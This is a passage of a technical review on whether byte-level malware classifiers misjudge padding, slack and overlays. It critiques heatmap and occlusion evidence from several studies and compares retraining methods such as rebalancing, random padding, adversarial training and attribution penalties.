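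Occlusion can fail in the opposite direction when the padding is repetitive. If padding fills two identical windows that each produce a response of 0.8, replacing only one leaves the maximum unchanged, so neither window appears to have an effect. Replacing both lowers the score to 0.6, so an occlusion test for padding has to replace the whole padded region at once.

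## What heatmaps have shown about padding, and how to test them

In 2019, two research groups used heatmaps to find out what byte-level classifiers had learned, and came to opposite conclusions. Both groups asked whether a network classifies a program by its content or by incidental features of the file, though neither study was mainly about padding.

### The 2019 dispute over file headers

Demetrio and colleagues computed integrated gradients for a 1 MB version of MalConv trained on the EMBER collection. In the heatmap of one malicious file, many bytes of the DOS header had attributions, some towards malware and some towards harmless. Windows needs only two values from that header. The researchers described the rest as the same in every Windows program, so those bytes can't help to identify malware. When they added up the attributions by region, the code had a large total, but the PE header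 and optional header outweighed it. They concluded that MalConv may have learned a spurious correlation between the labels and the way headers are formed. (Their abstract goes further and says that the network learned nothing meaningful from the code, which is hard to square with the code's large total.)

Coull and Gardner studied a deeper network with five convolutional layers that read the first 100 KB of each file. They trained copies of it on up to 15.6 million files and computed heatmaps for six files from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit ransomware families. The heatmaps showed high attributions for features that malware analysts also use, such as a checksum of zero, a missing entry for a digital signature and the names of certain imported functions. They saw a stark contrast with MalConv, which they credited to the depth of their network and the amount of training data. Slides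 on the same work from FireEye (2019) describe the results more cautiously, as only partly contradicting the MalConv findings.

The two sets of findings overlap. The checksum and the signature entry are both fields in the optional header, so the deeper network also relied on headers, and the disagreement is mostly about whether header information is meaningful. Coull and Gardner also found that the Rich header, a block of data that only Microsoft's linker adds, lowered the malware score, probably because much malware is built with other tools. Human experts use the same clue, but it identifies the linker rather than what the program does, so harmless software built with a different linker doesn't get the lower score.

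The choice of attribution method may also explain part of the contrast. Demetrio and colleagues compared each file with an empty one, so a header byte could get an attribution even if every program has the same byte there. Coull and Gardner used GradientSHAP, which compares a file with other real files. When a byte is identical in all of them, the difference in the formula is zero and so is the attribution. Standard DOS header bytes would therefore stay blank in their heatmaps even if their network used those bytes exactly as MalConv does. Neither group tried the other's method on its own network, so the results can't separate the effect of network depth from the effect of the method.

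Coull and Gardner trained one copy of their network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one feature. In that copy, the most active filter in the first layer responded only to padding between sections. This doesn't mean that the network counted padding as malicious. Harmless files produced 45 per cent of the copy's strongest first-layer responses, and the researchers didn't list padding among the features that mattered most to the final score. The dropout copy was also the weakest of the three they trained, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.869, against 0.943 for the best.

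In 2020, Bose, Barao and Liu analyzed MalConv. Perasso and colleagues cite this analysis and the work of Demetrio and colleagues as evidence that networks like MalConv learn useless features, which may make them less robust. They add that none of these studies measured how much the networks relied on those features.

### Slack bytes in 420 files

Perasso and colleagues made that measurement on 210 malicious files, 30 from each of seven types such as ransomware and keyloggers, and 210 harmless files from a new installation of Windows 11. They tested MalConv and BBDNN, which has the same design as Coull and Gardner's network. Both were trained on EMBER. For each file, they computed integrated gradients with the empty file as the baseline and measured the share of the squared attributions in each region. Malware often renames or removes the .text section, so they defined the code as the first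 section marked executable.

The table gives the average shares. The last column is the remainder, which includes the PE header, data and resources.

| Network | Files | DOS header | Slack | Code | Overlay | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | harmless | 4.9% | 25.7% | 53.9% | 0% | 15.5% |
| MalConv | malicious | 7.1% | 9.1% | 51.1% | 0% | 32.7% |
| BBDNN | harmless | 2.3% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 0% | 8.9% |
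| BBDNN | malicious | 2.7% | 11.2% | 55.3% | 0% | 30.8% |

By this measure, the code outweighs the headers even in MalConv, contrary to the 2019 finding. Both results can be correct, because Demetrio and colleagues added up signed attributions, so positive and negative values within the code cancelled out, whereas squares don't cancel. They also appear to have based their regional totals on a single file.

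The figures for slack are the most striking. In harmless files, slack accounted for a quarter of MalConv's relevance and two fifths of BBDNN's, although it contains nothing the program uses. The researchers summarised each network with one score, the share of the code minus the shares of the DOS header, slack and overlay. Both scores were positive, at 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN, and Perasso and colleagues concluded that both networks rely mostly on code. Calculating the same score separately for each class gives a less reassuring result:

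| Network | Harmless files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| BBDNN | 0.05 | 0.41 |

In harmless files, BBDNN gave almost as much weight to useless regions as to code. The combined score of 0.25 hides this. (The average of BBDNN's two class scores is 0.23, slightly below the published figure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

#### Why the slack figures don't show suspicion

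The 40.8 per cent figure does not show whether slack pushed harmless files towards a malicious or a harmless verdict from BBDNN, because squaring removes the sign. The network could have learned to recognise the slack that a common linker leaves in legitimate software, much as Coull and Gardner's network recognised the Rich header. Slack would then lead the network to miss malware built with the same linker, rather than cause false positives. Perasso and colleagues do show direction in one graph of MalConv's average attributions by position in the file, but they give no signed total for slack.

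The shares also don't measure how strong the effect was, because the calculation scales each file's total to 100 per cent. Suppose the squared attributions add up to 0.01 in a malicious file and 0.0001 in a harmless one. With BBDNN's average shares, slack accounts for about 0.0011 in the malicious file and 0.00004 in the harmless one. The slack total is then about 27 times as large in the malicious file, even though slack has a smaller share there. A gap this large is plausible because the attributions of a file that scores near zero must add up to almost zero, although they could also do so if large positive and negative values cancelled out.

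The amount of slack in the files also matters, and the paper doesn't report it. The researchers acknowledge that larger regions contribute more to the result. If the Windows files had three times as much slack as the malware within the first 100 KB, much of the difference between the classes could come from the amount of slack alone.

#### The zero for overlays

The overlay had no relevance for either network in either class. Perasso and colleagues suggest that the networks may ignore it, but point out that many files were too long to be processed in full. BBDNN's input limit truncated 283 of the 420 files, and MalConv's truncated 100.

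Truncation can't be the whole explanation, because MalConv still received 320 complete files, including any overlays. It would be surprising if two different networks gave exactly zero to every overlay they received. Perhaps few of the shorter files had an overlay, but the paper doesn't give the number. The zero is therefore weak evidence that the networks ignore overlays, and the study provides little evidence about appended padding, the kind found in most of the inflated malware described earlier.

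### Blank areas in byte images

Research on byte images gives a clearer example of a network using blank space. *The Road Less Traveled* tested a network that sorted malware into 15 families. For most families, the heatmaps highlighted the top of the image, the bottom or both. For the Debris worm family, they highlighted the area just after the PE header more than the header itself. When the researchers averaged all the Debris images, they found an empty area there that is unique to the family.

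The blank area helped the network distinguish Debris from 14 other kinds of malware, but the network was given no harmless files, so the finding doesn't show that a blank area would make a program look malicious. The 208 Debris samples also all date from 2015 and may be close copies of one another. If they are, a single version of a build tool could have produced the blank area.

This network may also rely on overlays. When the researchers packed the malware with UPX, the heatmaps shifted from the top of the picture towards the bottom. UPX rewrites the headers and sections but copies the overlay unchanged, so the researchers concluded that the network was now relying on the overlay, the only part that stayed the same. That is plausible, but they identified the overlay only by its position in the picture and didn't check the highlighted areas against the section table.

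### Do the highlighted sections matter?

De Jonge traced heatmaps back to named sections and then tested whether the network depended on them. The network sorted about 1,500 synthetic test files into 14 classes with 99.93 per cent accuracy. For the Windows files, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all gave the highest average scores to the same three sections. The table compares their scores with those of the code. Each method has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a column.

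| Section | Contents | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .rdata | constants and text | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.420 |
| .eh_frame | error-handling records | 0.685 | 0.357 | 0.389 |
| .data | variables | 0.634 | 0.532 | 0.410 |
| .text | code | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.317 |

The compiler generates .eh_frame automatically, so its contents mostly reflect the build tools and not the program's behaviour. De Jonge therefore suspects the network partly identified families by their compiler, which is similar to using the Rich header.

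To test the rankings, de Jonge blacked out the highest-ranked sections of each family and ran the network again. Blacking out the top section lowered accuracy to 62.9 per cent with SHAP's ranking and 77.0 per cent with Grad-CAM's. Blacking out the top three lowered it to below 50 per cent with all three methods, while blacking out three random sections lowered it to roughly 72 per cent on average over five runs. The rankings therefore did clearly better than chance, though about 28 points of the drop of at least 50 would have occurred with three random sections.

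The random sections didn't have to match the highlighted ones in size, so larger masks could explain some of the remaining difference. De Jonge found almost no correlation between a section's size and its attribution (0.097 for Grad-CAM and 0.125 for SHAP). Size is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but using masks of equal size would have been a more direct check.

The score for the .bss section shows how rough the mapping is. In Linux programs, Grad-CAM gave .bss 0.528, slightly more than the code's 0.525. But .bss reserves memory for variables with no starting value and normally takes up no space in the file. The section table still gives it a size, so the method probably assigned it rows that belong to whatever comes next. A padding heatmap could be wrong in the same way if the software that produces it relies on declared sizes without checking which bytes are present.

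#### When a bright region isn't needed

Another thesis from the same project, *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rietveldt, 2026), found a clear mismatch between how strongly heatmaps highlighted a section and how much that section mattered to the classification. Rietveldt trained separate networks on files altered by 11 packers and made the heatmaps with ScoreCAM, which weights each channel by the network's output on an image masked with that channel rather than by gradients. Rietveldt then replaced selected sections with random noise and, as a control, did the same to randomly placed regions of equal size.

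Two of the packers compressed only the code section. ScoreCAM marked that section almost as strongly as in unpacked files, yet the network's F1 score stayed at about 0.999 when noise replaced the compressed code. Noise in random regions of the same size lowered the score to 0.87. Rietveldt concluded that the network didn't depend on the compressed code and that strong heat on a region doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

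Padding complicates this result. Compression had shrunk the code, and zeros filled the rest of the section. Rietveldt replaced only the compressed bytes, but the heatmap score apparently covered the whole section, so some of the heat may have been on the padding. Compressed data also looks much like random noise, so replacing it with noise may have changed little that the network could detect, a bias Rietveldt acknowledges.

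Heatmaps can also be consistent and still mark the wrong bytes. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, added slight noise to greyscale byte images and computed the heatmaps again. On average, 84 per cent of the pixels in the brightest fifth stayed the same. They then covered the brightest pixels step by step and recorded the network's average confidence, which was 0.075. When they started from a blank picture and revealed the brightest pixels first, the average was 0.131. A large difference between the two averages would mean that the bright pixels contain most of what the network needs. The difference was 0.056, the second lowest among eight kinds of image. The network identified the right family for only 59 per cent of the greyscale test images, so its confidence had little room to vary, which may partly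 explain the small difference.

### Why zeros are a poor replacement

An occlusion test shows the effect of a region only if the replacement removes the feature that the network uses. Replacing padding with zeros often doesn't remove it, because long runs of zeros are a common form of padding.

If the padding already consists of zeros, overwriting it with zeros changes nothing, so the measured effect is exactly zero however much the network relies on the padding. If the padding repeats some other value, the test replaces one uniform run with another. If the region contains code, the zeros look like added padding.

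In the earlier worked example, padding raised a harmless file's score from 0.14 to 0.69. The file's other features gave log-odds of −1.5, the presence of padding added 2.30, and its absence subtracted 0.33. Suppose the classifier counts any long uniform run as padding, and the file's code contributes −1.0 of the −1.5.

| Test | Score before | Score after | Correct score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the padding with zeros | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
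| Replace the code with zeros in the unpadded file | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The first test misses the entire effect of the padding. In the second, the other features give −0.5 and the new run of zeros adds 2.30, so the log-odds rise to 1.80. With neither code nor padding, the log-odds would be −0.83, a score of 0.30. The second test therefore makes the code look like much stronger evidence that the file is harmless than it is.

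De Jonge got similar results with zeros and with noise, but for named sections rather than padding alone. Fill tokens can replace an overlay but not slack. To test slack, a developer can replace it with slack of the same length from several other programs, keeping the position the same, and see how much the score varies. The replacement bytes are then of a kind that appeared in such gaps in the network's training data.

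### Tests that isolate padding

A more reliable approach is to leave the program alone and change only the padding. The developer should compare the headers and sections before and after each change to confirm that they are identical, byte for byte. Three kinds of change answer different questions:

| Change | Files to use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Add filler | harmless files without padding | how many new false positives padding causes |
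| Remove filler | padded files that the classifier flags | how many verdicts depend on padding |
| Replace filler with other data of the same length | the same padded files | whether the content or the length matters |

Suppose a classifier flags 10 of 1,000 harmless files. It flags 60 after the developer appends uniform filler to all of them, but 15 if the developer instead appends the same amount of data from ordinary installers. The filler adds 50 false positives and the installer data adds 5, so the classifier is responding mainly to the uniform content. If it had flagged 60 files in both cases, length would be the more likely cause.

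The number of files limits what such a test can rule out. If the verdict changes for none of n files, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. With the 210 harmless files that Perasso and colleagues used, an error that affects 1.4 per cent of files could go unnoticed. With 3,000 files, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent. The files also need to come from many developers and include installers, or the result will apply only to a narrow kind of software.

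Padding beyond the network's input limit can't change the score, so the developer should use files that fit within the limit even with their padding, and report longer files separately.

Padding can also change the shape of a byte image, because many systems set the image's width according to the file's size. In the scheme that Rietveldt used, a 28,000-byte program gives an image 64 pixels wide and 438 rows high. Adding 4,000 bytes of filler moves it into the next size band, and the image becomes 128 pixels wide and 250 rows high. Every row is then different, even though the program's own bytes are the same. Keeping the original width avoids this, although resizing will still squeeze the program into fewer rows. Replacing existing filler with other data doesn't change the image's shape, so it is the cleaner test for a network of this kind.

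Slack is harder to add or remove, because later sections would move. A developer with the source code can build the program with 512-byte and 4,096-byte alignment and compare the scores. The headers and section positions will also differ slightly, so a change in score isn't conclusive unless replacing the slack's contents also changes the score.

#### Comparing padding with other regions

A developer who masks padding to check a heatmap needs a control, because masking almost anything can disturb a network. The usual control is to mask random regions of the same size many times and compare the average effect. This control is biased when the region is large. Rietveldt found that masking the code of unpacked files lowered the F1 score to 0.67, while masking random regions of the same size lowered it to 0.39. The code section is usually the largest part of the file, so a random mask of that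 size tends to cover several smaller sections that the network needs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the code was unimportant.

The same would happen with an overlay that fills half the file. Random masks of that size would destroy much of the program, so the padding would look unimportant by comparison even if removing it reversed the verdict. The control shows whether padding matters more than an average stretch of the file, but to learn whether padding causes errors, the developer has to look at how the score changes and how many files cross the threshold.

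#### Repeating the heatmap

A padding heatmap should also look similar under a different baseline, since a baseline of zeros hides any padding made of zeros. The empty file and a varied set of real files are useful baselines to compare. If padding has a large attribution against the empty file and almost none against the real files, the real files probably contain similar bytes at the same positions.

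Repeating the heatmap with another method helps only if the two methods calculate different things. Bhavikatti and Stamp compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM and found differences of less than a millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. Their network averages each channel over all positions before its last layers, so every position in a channel has the same gradient. Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients therefore changes nothing, and the two methods perform the same calculation. This explains the result more fully than the network's coarse final grid, which is the reason Bhavikatti and Stamp give. ResNet-18, the network in both Delft theses, also averages its channels this way. For such networks, agreement between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is no evidence that either is right, and a test that removes the padding is a much better check.

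### Is padding treated as malicious?

Published heatmaps support the claim that classifiers respond to padding. Coull and Gardner's padding filter, the shares of slack in Perasso and colleagues' results and the blank area in Debris come from different networks and methods, so it is unlikely that all three are artefacts.

There is much less evidence that classifiers treat padding as a sign of malware. None of the three results shows padding raising the malware score of a harmless file. The closest evidence comes from the two studies by Fleshman and colleagues described earlier, but one concerns the fill token, which isn't in the file, and the other concerns packing, which also hides the program's content. A classifier would probably learn to do this if padding were much more common in the malware it was trained on than in the harmless files, as the worked example with likelihood ratios shows.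 But none of the heatmap studies counted the padded files in both classes, so we can't tell whether their training data was like this.

Perasso and colleagues could supply some of the missing evidence with little extra work by reporting the signed total for slack in each class from the same 420 files. If the total for harmless files were negative, slack would be helping those files pass, and the main risk would be missed malware. A positive total would be the first direct indication from a heatmap that slack counts against harmless software. Adding and removing padding would then show how many false positives it causes.

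## Retraining a classifier that misjudges padding

If tests show that padding causes false positives, a developer can retrain the classifier to rely less on padding. Raising the threshold would also clear some harmless files, but it would let through malware that contains no padding. Retraining can address the specific error if the developer knows which bytes cause it.

### From false positives to a tested repair

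The work takes six steps:

1. Run the classifier on harmless files that played no part in training, and collect the ones it flags. The files should come from many developers and include installers.
2. Compute a heatmap for each false positive and group the files by the region with the largest contribution towards malware. The developer has the network's weights and can use gradient-based methods. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) found that explanations computed from a network's internals were more concise and sparse than those that treat it as a black box.
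3. Change only the padding in each group and score the files again.
4. Choose a repair for the cause that this test confirms.
5. Retrain several times from different random starting points, because two runs of the same training can differ by more than the repair changes.
6. Test the result on files held back by date and source.

Suppose a classifier flags 100 harmless files and the heatmaps mark the overlay in 40 of them. Replacing the overlay's filler brings 25 of the 40 below the threshold. A repair aimed at overlay padding should fix those 25. In the other 15, the verdict doesn't depend on the overlay even though the heatmaps mark it, so the developer has to look for another cause.

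The last step matters because malware collections contain many near-copies. A random split puts copies of one program, padded by the same tool, into both the training and test files, so a classifier that still relies on padding gets good results. Testing on malware newer than any training file, and on harmless programs from developers who don't appear in the training set, makes such misleading results less likely. The final test also can't include the false positives that guided the repair.

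### Adding padded harmless files

In the earlier worked example, padding occurred in 30 per cent of 10,000 malicious files and 3 per cent of 10,000 harmless ones. It raised a harmless file from 0.18, its score on its other features, to 0.69. The most direct repair is to add padded harmless files until the two shares match. If n is the number of new files,

(300 + n) / (10,000 + n) = 0.30

which gives n = 2,700 / 0.70, or about 3,857. Padding is then equally common in both classes. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and it adds ln 1 = 0 to the log-odds.

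The harmless class has now grown to 13,857 files, and training on more harmless than malicious files lowers all the network's scores, here by ln(13,857 / 10,000) = 0.33 in log-odds. The flagged file would score 0.14, but a malicious file would drop from 0.55 to 0.47 and be classified as harmless. To prevent this, the developer reweights the classes so that an error on a harmless file counts 10,000 / 13,857 = 0.72 times as much as before. The flagged file's score then returns to 0.18.

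Other changes to the training set also make the shares equal:

| Change | Number of files |
|---|---|
| Collect more padded harmless files | 3,857 added |
| Append filler to harmless files already in the set | 2,700 altered |
| Count each padded harmless file 13.9 times | none added |
| Discard padded malware | 2,784 removed |
| Collect more unpadded malware | 90,000 added |

Appending filler is the easiest way to get new examples, and it leaves the classes the same size. But it teaches the network nothing about installers, whose overlays contain real data. Counting the same 300 files almost 14 times adds no variety, so the network may simply memorise them, and any wrong label among them does proportionally more harm. Discarding padded malware removes more than a quarter of the malicious files.

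The developer needs to compare the shares separately for each kind and size of padding, because the totals can match even when the two classes contain different kinds. If the malware mostly has long runs of one value and the new harmless files mostly have compressed installer data, the network can still use the uniform runs to identify malware. The developer also needs to compare file lengths, because adding large amounts of filler only to harmless files could teach the network that long files are safe.

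Adding too many padded harmless files reverses the error, so that the classifier treats padding as a sign that a file is harmless. With 10,000 new files instead of 3,857, padding would occur in 51.5 per cent of the harmless class and 30 per cent of the malicious one, and would subtract 0.54 from the log-odds that a file is malicious. If a malicious file's other features gave log-odds of 0.40, padding the file would lower its score from 0.60 to 0.47.

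Even with an exact balance, retraining can make the classifier miss malware it used to catch. For example, the other features of a padded malicious file might give log-odds of −0.8. The original classifier adds 2.30 for the padding, scores the file 0.82 and catches it. The rebalanced one scores it 0.31 and lets it pass. The number of such files depends on how much other evidence the classifier finds in padded malware, so the developer has to measure the lost detections on real samples.

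### Learning from individual errors

Besides rebalancing the whole training set, a developer can build new examples from each mistake. The developers of LEMNA, an explanation method for security classifiers, tried this in 2018. For each error, they found the five features that had misled the network most. They made copies of the misclassified example, replaced those features with random values, and gave the copies the correct label. They then added the copies to the training data and retrained the network.

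One of their networks located the beginnings of functions in machine code. Compilers often pad the space between functions with filler instructions so that the next function starts at a convenient address. The network had learned to associate this padding with the start of a function, so it sometimes reported a false start where a compiler had put the same padding inside a function. Retraining a second network, which detected malicious PDF documents, cut its false positives from 13 to 5 and its misses from 28 to 10 in a test on 3,000 documents.

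The counts before and after retraining appear to come from the same test data whose errors supplied the new training examples. If so, the network may have learned those particular cases, and the improvement on new documents could be smaller. Testing on files held out of training would avoid this problem.

LEMNA may also be less reliable at identifying misleading features than its early results suggested. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) compared it with LIME on three classifiers by removing the parts of a program that each method ranked highest. On two of them, removing LEMNA's choices lowered the score less than removing LIME's.

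He and colleagues' own method retrains on three kinds of altered file:

| Starting file | Alteration | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Detected malware | Replace the parts marked as important | Harmless |
| Detected malware | Keep those parts and replace the others | Malicious |
| False positive | Replace either the marked parts or the others | Harmless |

The replacements come from harmless files that the classifier labelled correctly, which avoids the unnatural gaps that zeros would leave. He and colleagues tested the method on a Windows malware classifier with 23,307 harmless and 36,396 malicious files, a fifth of them kept for testing. Accuracy rose from 88.8 to 90.4 per cent, and the share of malware caught rose from 88.9 to 91.5 per cent. Before retraining, removing the parts that the heatmaps marked as suspicious had tended to raise the malware score, which they took as a sign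 that the classifier relied mostly on artefacts.

That classifier works from measurements of blocks of code, not raw bytes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method corrects errors about overlays or slack, and the method could make them worse. The first row of the table depends on the marked parts of malware being the harmful ones. If the heatmap marks padding instead, the method removes the padding, leaves the malicious code in place and labels the result harmless. The network then learns to treat the malicious code as safe and only the padding as suspicious. A developer using this method should first exclude malware in which most of the heat lies on padding.

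### Random padding in both classes

A developer can also keep padding from being a clue to a file's class without counting how many files in each class have it. The developer appends filler to randomly chosen training files from both classes, with the same probability and range of lengths. If the software picks new filler each time a file is used in training, the network trains on the same program with many different endings but the same label.

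Random padding doesn't remove the padding that was there before. The table applies it to the worked example, on the assumption that the network can't tell the new filler from the old:

| Training files | Malicious files padded | Harmless files padded | Padding adds to log-odds | Flagged file's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 3% | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Filler appended to half of each class | 65% | 51.5% | 0.23 | 0.22 |
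| Old filler removed first, then new filler on half | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.18 |

Most of the shortcut disappears in the second row only because the new filler resembles the old. If the original padding is a long run of one value and the developer appends random bytes, the network can keep its weight of 2.30 for uniform runs and learn to ignore random bytes. So the new filler has to include both the kinds that malware authors use and ordinary installer data.

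All the padding used for retraining should come from harmless sources. An overlay copied from malware may contain a stored malicious program, and labeling a file with that overlay as harmless would teach the network to overlook real payloads.

The same idea works for slack but takes more effort. The developer can replace the slack in each file with slack of the same length from a random program of either class, so that a linker's characteristic leftovers no longer correlate with one label. For byte images, the developer has to add the filler before converting the file to an image, since a longer file may get a different image width.

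There appear to be no published figures on how much random padding reduces false positives. The arithmetic in the table also still assumes that padding is independent of a file's other features.

### Training on the worst padding

Random filler prepares a network poorly for bytes that an attacker has chosen. In the tests by Suciu, Coull and Johns, random bytes fooled none of the models, so a network that trains on malware with random bytes appended makes few errors to learn from. Adversarial training looks for harder examples. For each training file, the software searches for the padding that the current network handles worst, then trains on the padded file with its correct label. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

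min over θ of the average of [ max over p of loss(f(x + p), y) ]

where x + p is the file with padding p, y is its label, and the loss is larger the further the score is from the label. The inner step finds the worst padding and the outer step corrects the network.

The toy network from the discussion of appended bytes shows the effect. It multiplied the highest response of filter A by 3 and subtracted twice the highest response of filter B. A malicious file scored 0.82, but its score fell to 0.21 when appended bytes raised B's response to 2.0. A common loss for a malicious file is minus the logarithm of its score. This loss is 0.20 for the original file and 1.54 for the padded one, so the padded file influences training much more.

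Suppose training reduces B's weight from 2 to 1. The padded file's total becomes 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7. Its score is now 0.67, so the network again classifies it as malware. But B also recognises ordinary programs. A harmless file with responses of 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B used to have a total of 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7 and a score of 0.33. Its total is now 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and its score of 0.52 makes it a false positive. Training against evasion alone can therefore add to the errors this repair was meant to reduce.

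To avoid that, the developer should search for the padding that most lowers the score of each malicious file and the padding that most raises the score of each harmless one. The search adds many passes through the network for every training file, which takes a lot of computation when each file is a million bytes long. It also covers only the changes that the developer allows, so a network trained on appended bytes may still fail when someone fills slack space or adds a section.

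### Penalising attribution on padding

All the repairs so far change the training files. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the training objective instead, so that the network pays a price for responding to regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. Their loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here n runs over the training examples, k over the classes and i over the input numbers. The first term is the usual one, where pₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The new middle term adds up the squared gradients only where Aₙᵢ is 1, which marks the inputs that should not matter; Aₙᵢ is 0 elsewhere. The developer sets λ₁ so that the first two terms are of similar size. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. For a byte-level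 classifier, x would be the embedding numbers.

This method suits padding better than most features of malware. He et al. rejected such penalties as impractical for their work because experts would have to mark the malicious functions in every training file. But software can mark an overlay automatically, using the section table to find its boundary, though it still has to distinguish filler from an installer's data or a certificate. Ross et al. chose a penalty over deleting the marked inputs because people's marks may be wrong, and a penalised network can still use a region if it helps enough.

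Ross and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits resembles the padding problem. They added a small grey square to a corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network's accuracy was 99.6 per cent on the training images but only 55 per cent on the test images, compared with 96 per cent for a network trained and tested without the squares. Heatmaps showed that the network relied on the squares, and they report that the penalty overcame this.

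#### A gap at the threshold

With only two classes, this penalty is weakest for borderline files, whose verdicts padding can most easily reverse. If z is the log-odds and p the malware score, the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to z is 1 − 2p. The penalty scales with the square of this factor, which is 0.96 for a file with a score of 0.99 and 0.14 for the flagged file with a score of 0.69. At a score of exactly 0.5, the penalty is zero however strongly padding affects z. Penalising the gradient of z itself avoids this weakness.

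#### A blank heatmap with the same error

A small gradient doesn't prove that padding has no effect. Let s measure how closely part of a file resembles filler, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for pure filler, and suppose the network adds

2.30 × (3s² − 2s³)

to the log-odds. The slope of this curve is 2.30 × 6s(1 − s), which is zero at both ends. If every training file has either no filler or pure filler, the penalty is zero for all of them. A heatmap of plain gradients leaves the padding blank, and yet padding still adds the full 2.30 and the harmless file still scores 0.69.

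A developer can reduce this risk by directly penalising the change in the network's output, z, when the padding changes. The training software makes a second version x′ of each file x that differs only in its padding, and adds (z(x) − z(x′))² to the loss. For the flagged file, z is 0.80 with padding and −1.50 without it, so the penalty is 2.30² = 5.3, even if the gradient is zero at both points. This method combines a penalty with the altered files used in random padding, and it doubles the number of files the network has to process.

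#### The next shortcut

When a penalty stops a network from using one clue, the network learns to use something else that predicts the label, which may be another shortcut. Ross and colleagues showed this on tiny colour images that two rules could classify equally well. One rule compared the four corner pixels and the other compared three pixels in the top row. Their network always learned the corner rule. When they penalised use of the corners, it learned the top-row rule and stayed accurate. They normally had to mark the corners on about 5 per cent of the training images to cause this switch, but 50 marked images were enough if every training step included some of them.

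Both rules were valid in that experiment, but the rules a malware classifier learns may not be. When Mohammed and Zhang balanced packing between the classes, their classifiers made a comparable switch from compiler patterns to byte patterns from certificates. A network that can no longer use the overlay might instead use the fill token, which also reflects a file's length.

Ross and colleagues describe a way to look in advance for the clues a network might use next. They train a network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, train another network with a penalty on those inputs, and repeat. Each new network relies on something different, until no useful clues remain and accuracy collapses. With malware, an analyst could inspect each network's heatmaps to see which shortcuts a classifier might use in place of padding. Each round requires training a new network, so the method would take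 a lot of compute at MalConv's scale.

### Hiding regions chosen from a heatmap

A developer can black out a region instead of penalising attention to it. Two studies of byte images tested versions of this and reached different results, although neither was designed to correct errors about padding.

Brosolo and colleagues used heatmaps from two convolutional networks to mask images for a third network, a small transformer. They scaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, kept every pixel with a value above 0.3 in at least one of the two, and blacked out the rest. Then they trained the transformer on the masked images. They report gains in F1 score of 2 to 8 per cent. The table gives the best result on each of three collections of malware, next to the best convolutional network without masks:

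| Collection | Transformer, no mask | Transformer, best mask | Best convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big2015 (9 families) | 0.803 | 0.892 | 0.965 |
| MalImg (25 families) | 0.929 | 0.953 | 0.973 |
| VX-Zoo (15 families) | 0.871 | 0.892 | 0.955 |

The transformer improved with masking but still performed worse than the convolutional networks. Much of the gain may have come from passing on what stronger networks had already learned. A mask made from a network's heatmap can reveal which family that network predicted, so the outline of the black area is itself a clue. Brosolo and colleagues don't explain how they masked the test images. If they used average heatmaps for each family, they would have needed to know a test image's family to choose its mask.

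The type of heatmap also mattered. All the gains in the table come from HiResCAM masks. With Grad-CAM masks, three of six results were worse than with no mask and one was the same, although the paper's text claims that every mask beat the unmasked transformer.

The second study, *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, from August 2026, tested cutout, in which a network trains on the original images plus copies with a square blacked out. The researchers used 17 malware families with 1,000 samples each and made four or eight copies of every training image. They placed the squares at random, where a HiResCAM heatmap was dim, or where it was bright. The squares covered 5 to 30 per cent of the image. The table gives the best average accuracy over three runs, with photographs for comparison:

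| Training | Malware images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No cutout | 72.83% | 62.65% |
| Random squares | 71.55% | 62.76% |
| Squares on dim regions | 71.43% | 63.51% |
| Squares on bright regions | 70.66% | 60.85% |

Every form of cutout did worse than ordinary training on malware. Covering dim regions was sometimes slightly better than random placement and sometimes slightly worse, often by less than the variation between runs. On photographs, covering dim regions helped a little, which suggests that the method worked as intended. The study used one type of network and reports accuracy only on validation files, so the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain.

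#### Why the results differ

The studies addressed different questions. Brosolo and colleagues masked images permanently, so the transformer never had to classify the hidden regions, whereas the network in the cutout study trained on damaged copies and then had to classify complete images. Brosolo and colleagues also started with a weak classifier and gave it information from two better ones. In the cutout study, the network that supplied the heatmaps had the same design and training images as the one that learned from them, so its heatmaps added little new information.

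Squares are also poorly suited to executables. A square covering 10 per cent of a 224-by-224 image is about 71 pixels wide. In the file, it corresponds to dozens of separate stretches, each about a third of a row long, with untouched bytes between them, so it can damage several sections without hiding any of them completely. The fill is black, so a square that falls on zero padding changes nothing. The researchers suggest this as one possible reason for their result but didn't measure it.

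Neither experiment included harmless files, so neither measured false positives. Brosolo and colleagues' rule would harm a classifier that relies on padding, because the rule keeps the regions that a network uses and hides those it doesn't use. If the heatmap is bright on the padding, the mask leaves the padding visible and may cover code that the new network could have learned from. To correct the error, the mask has to cover padding that a test has confirmed as the cause.

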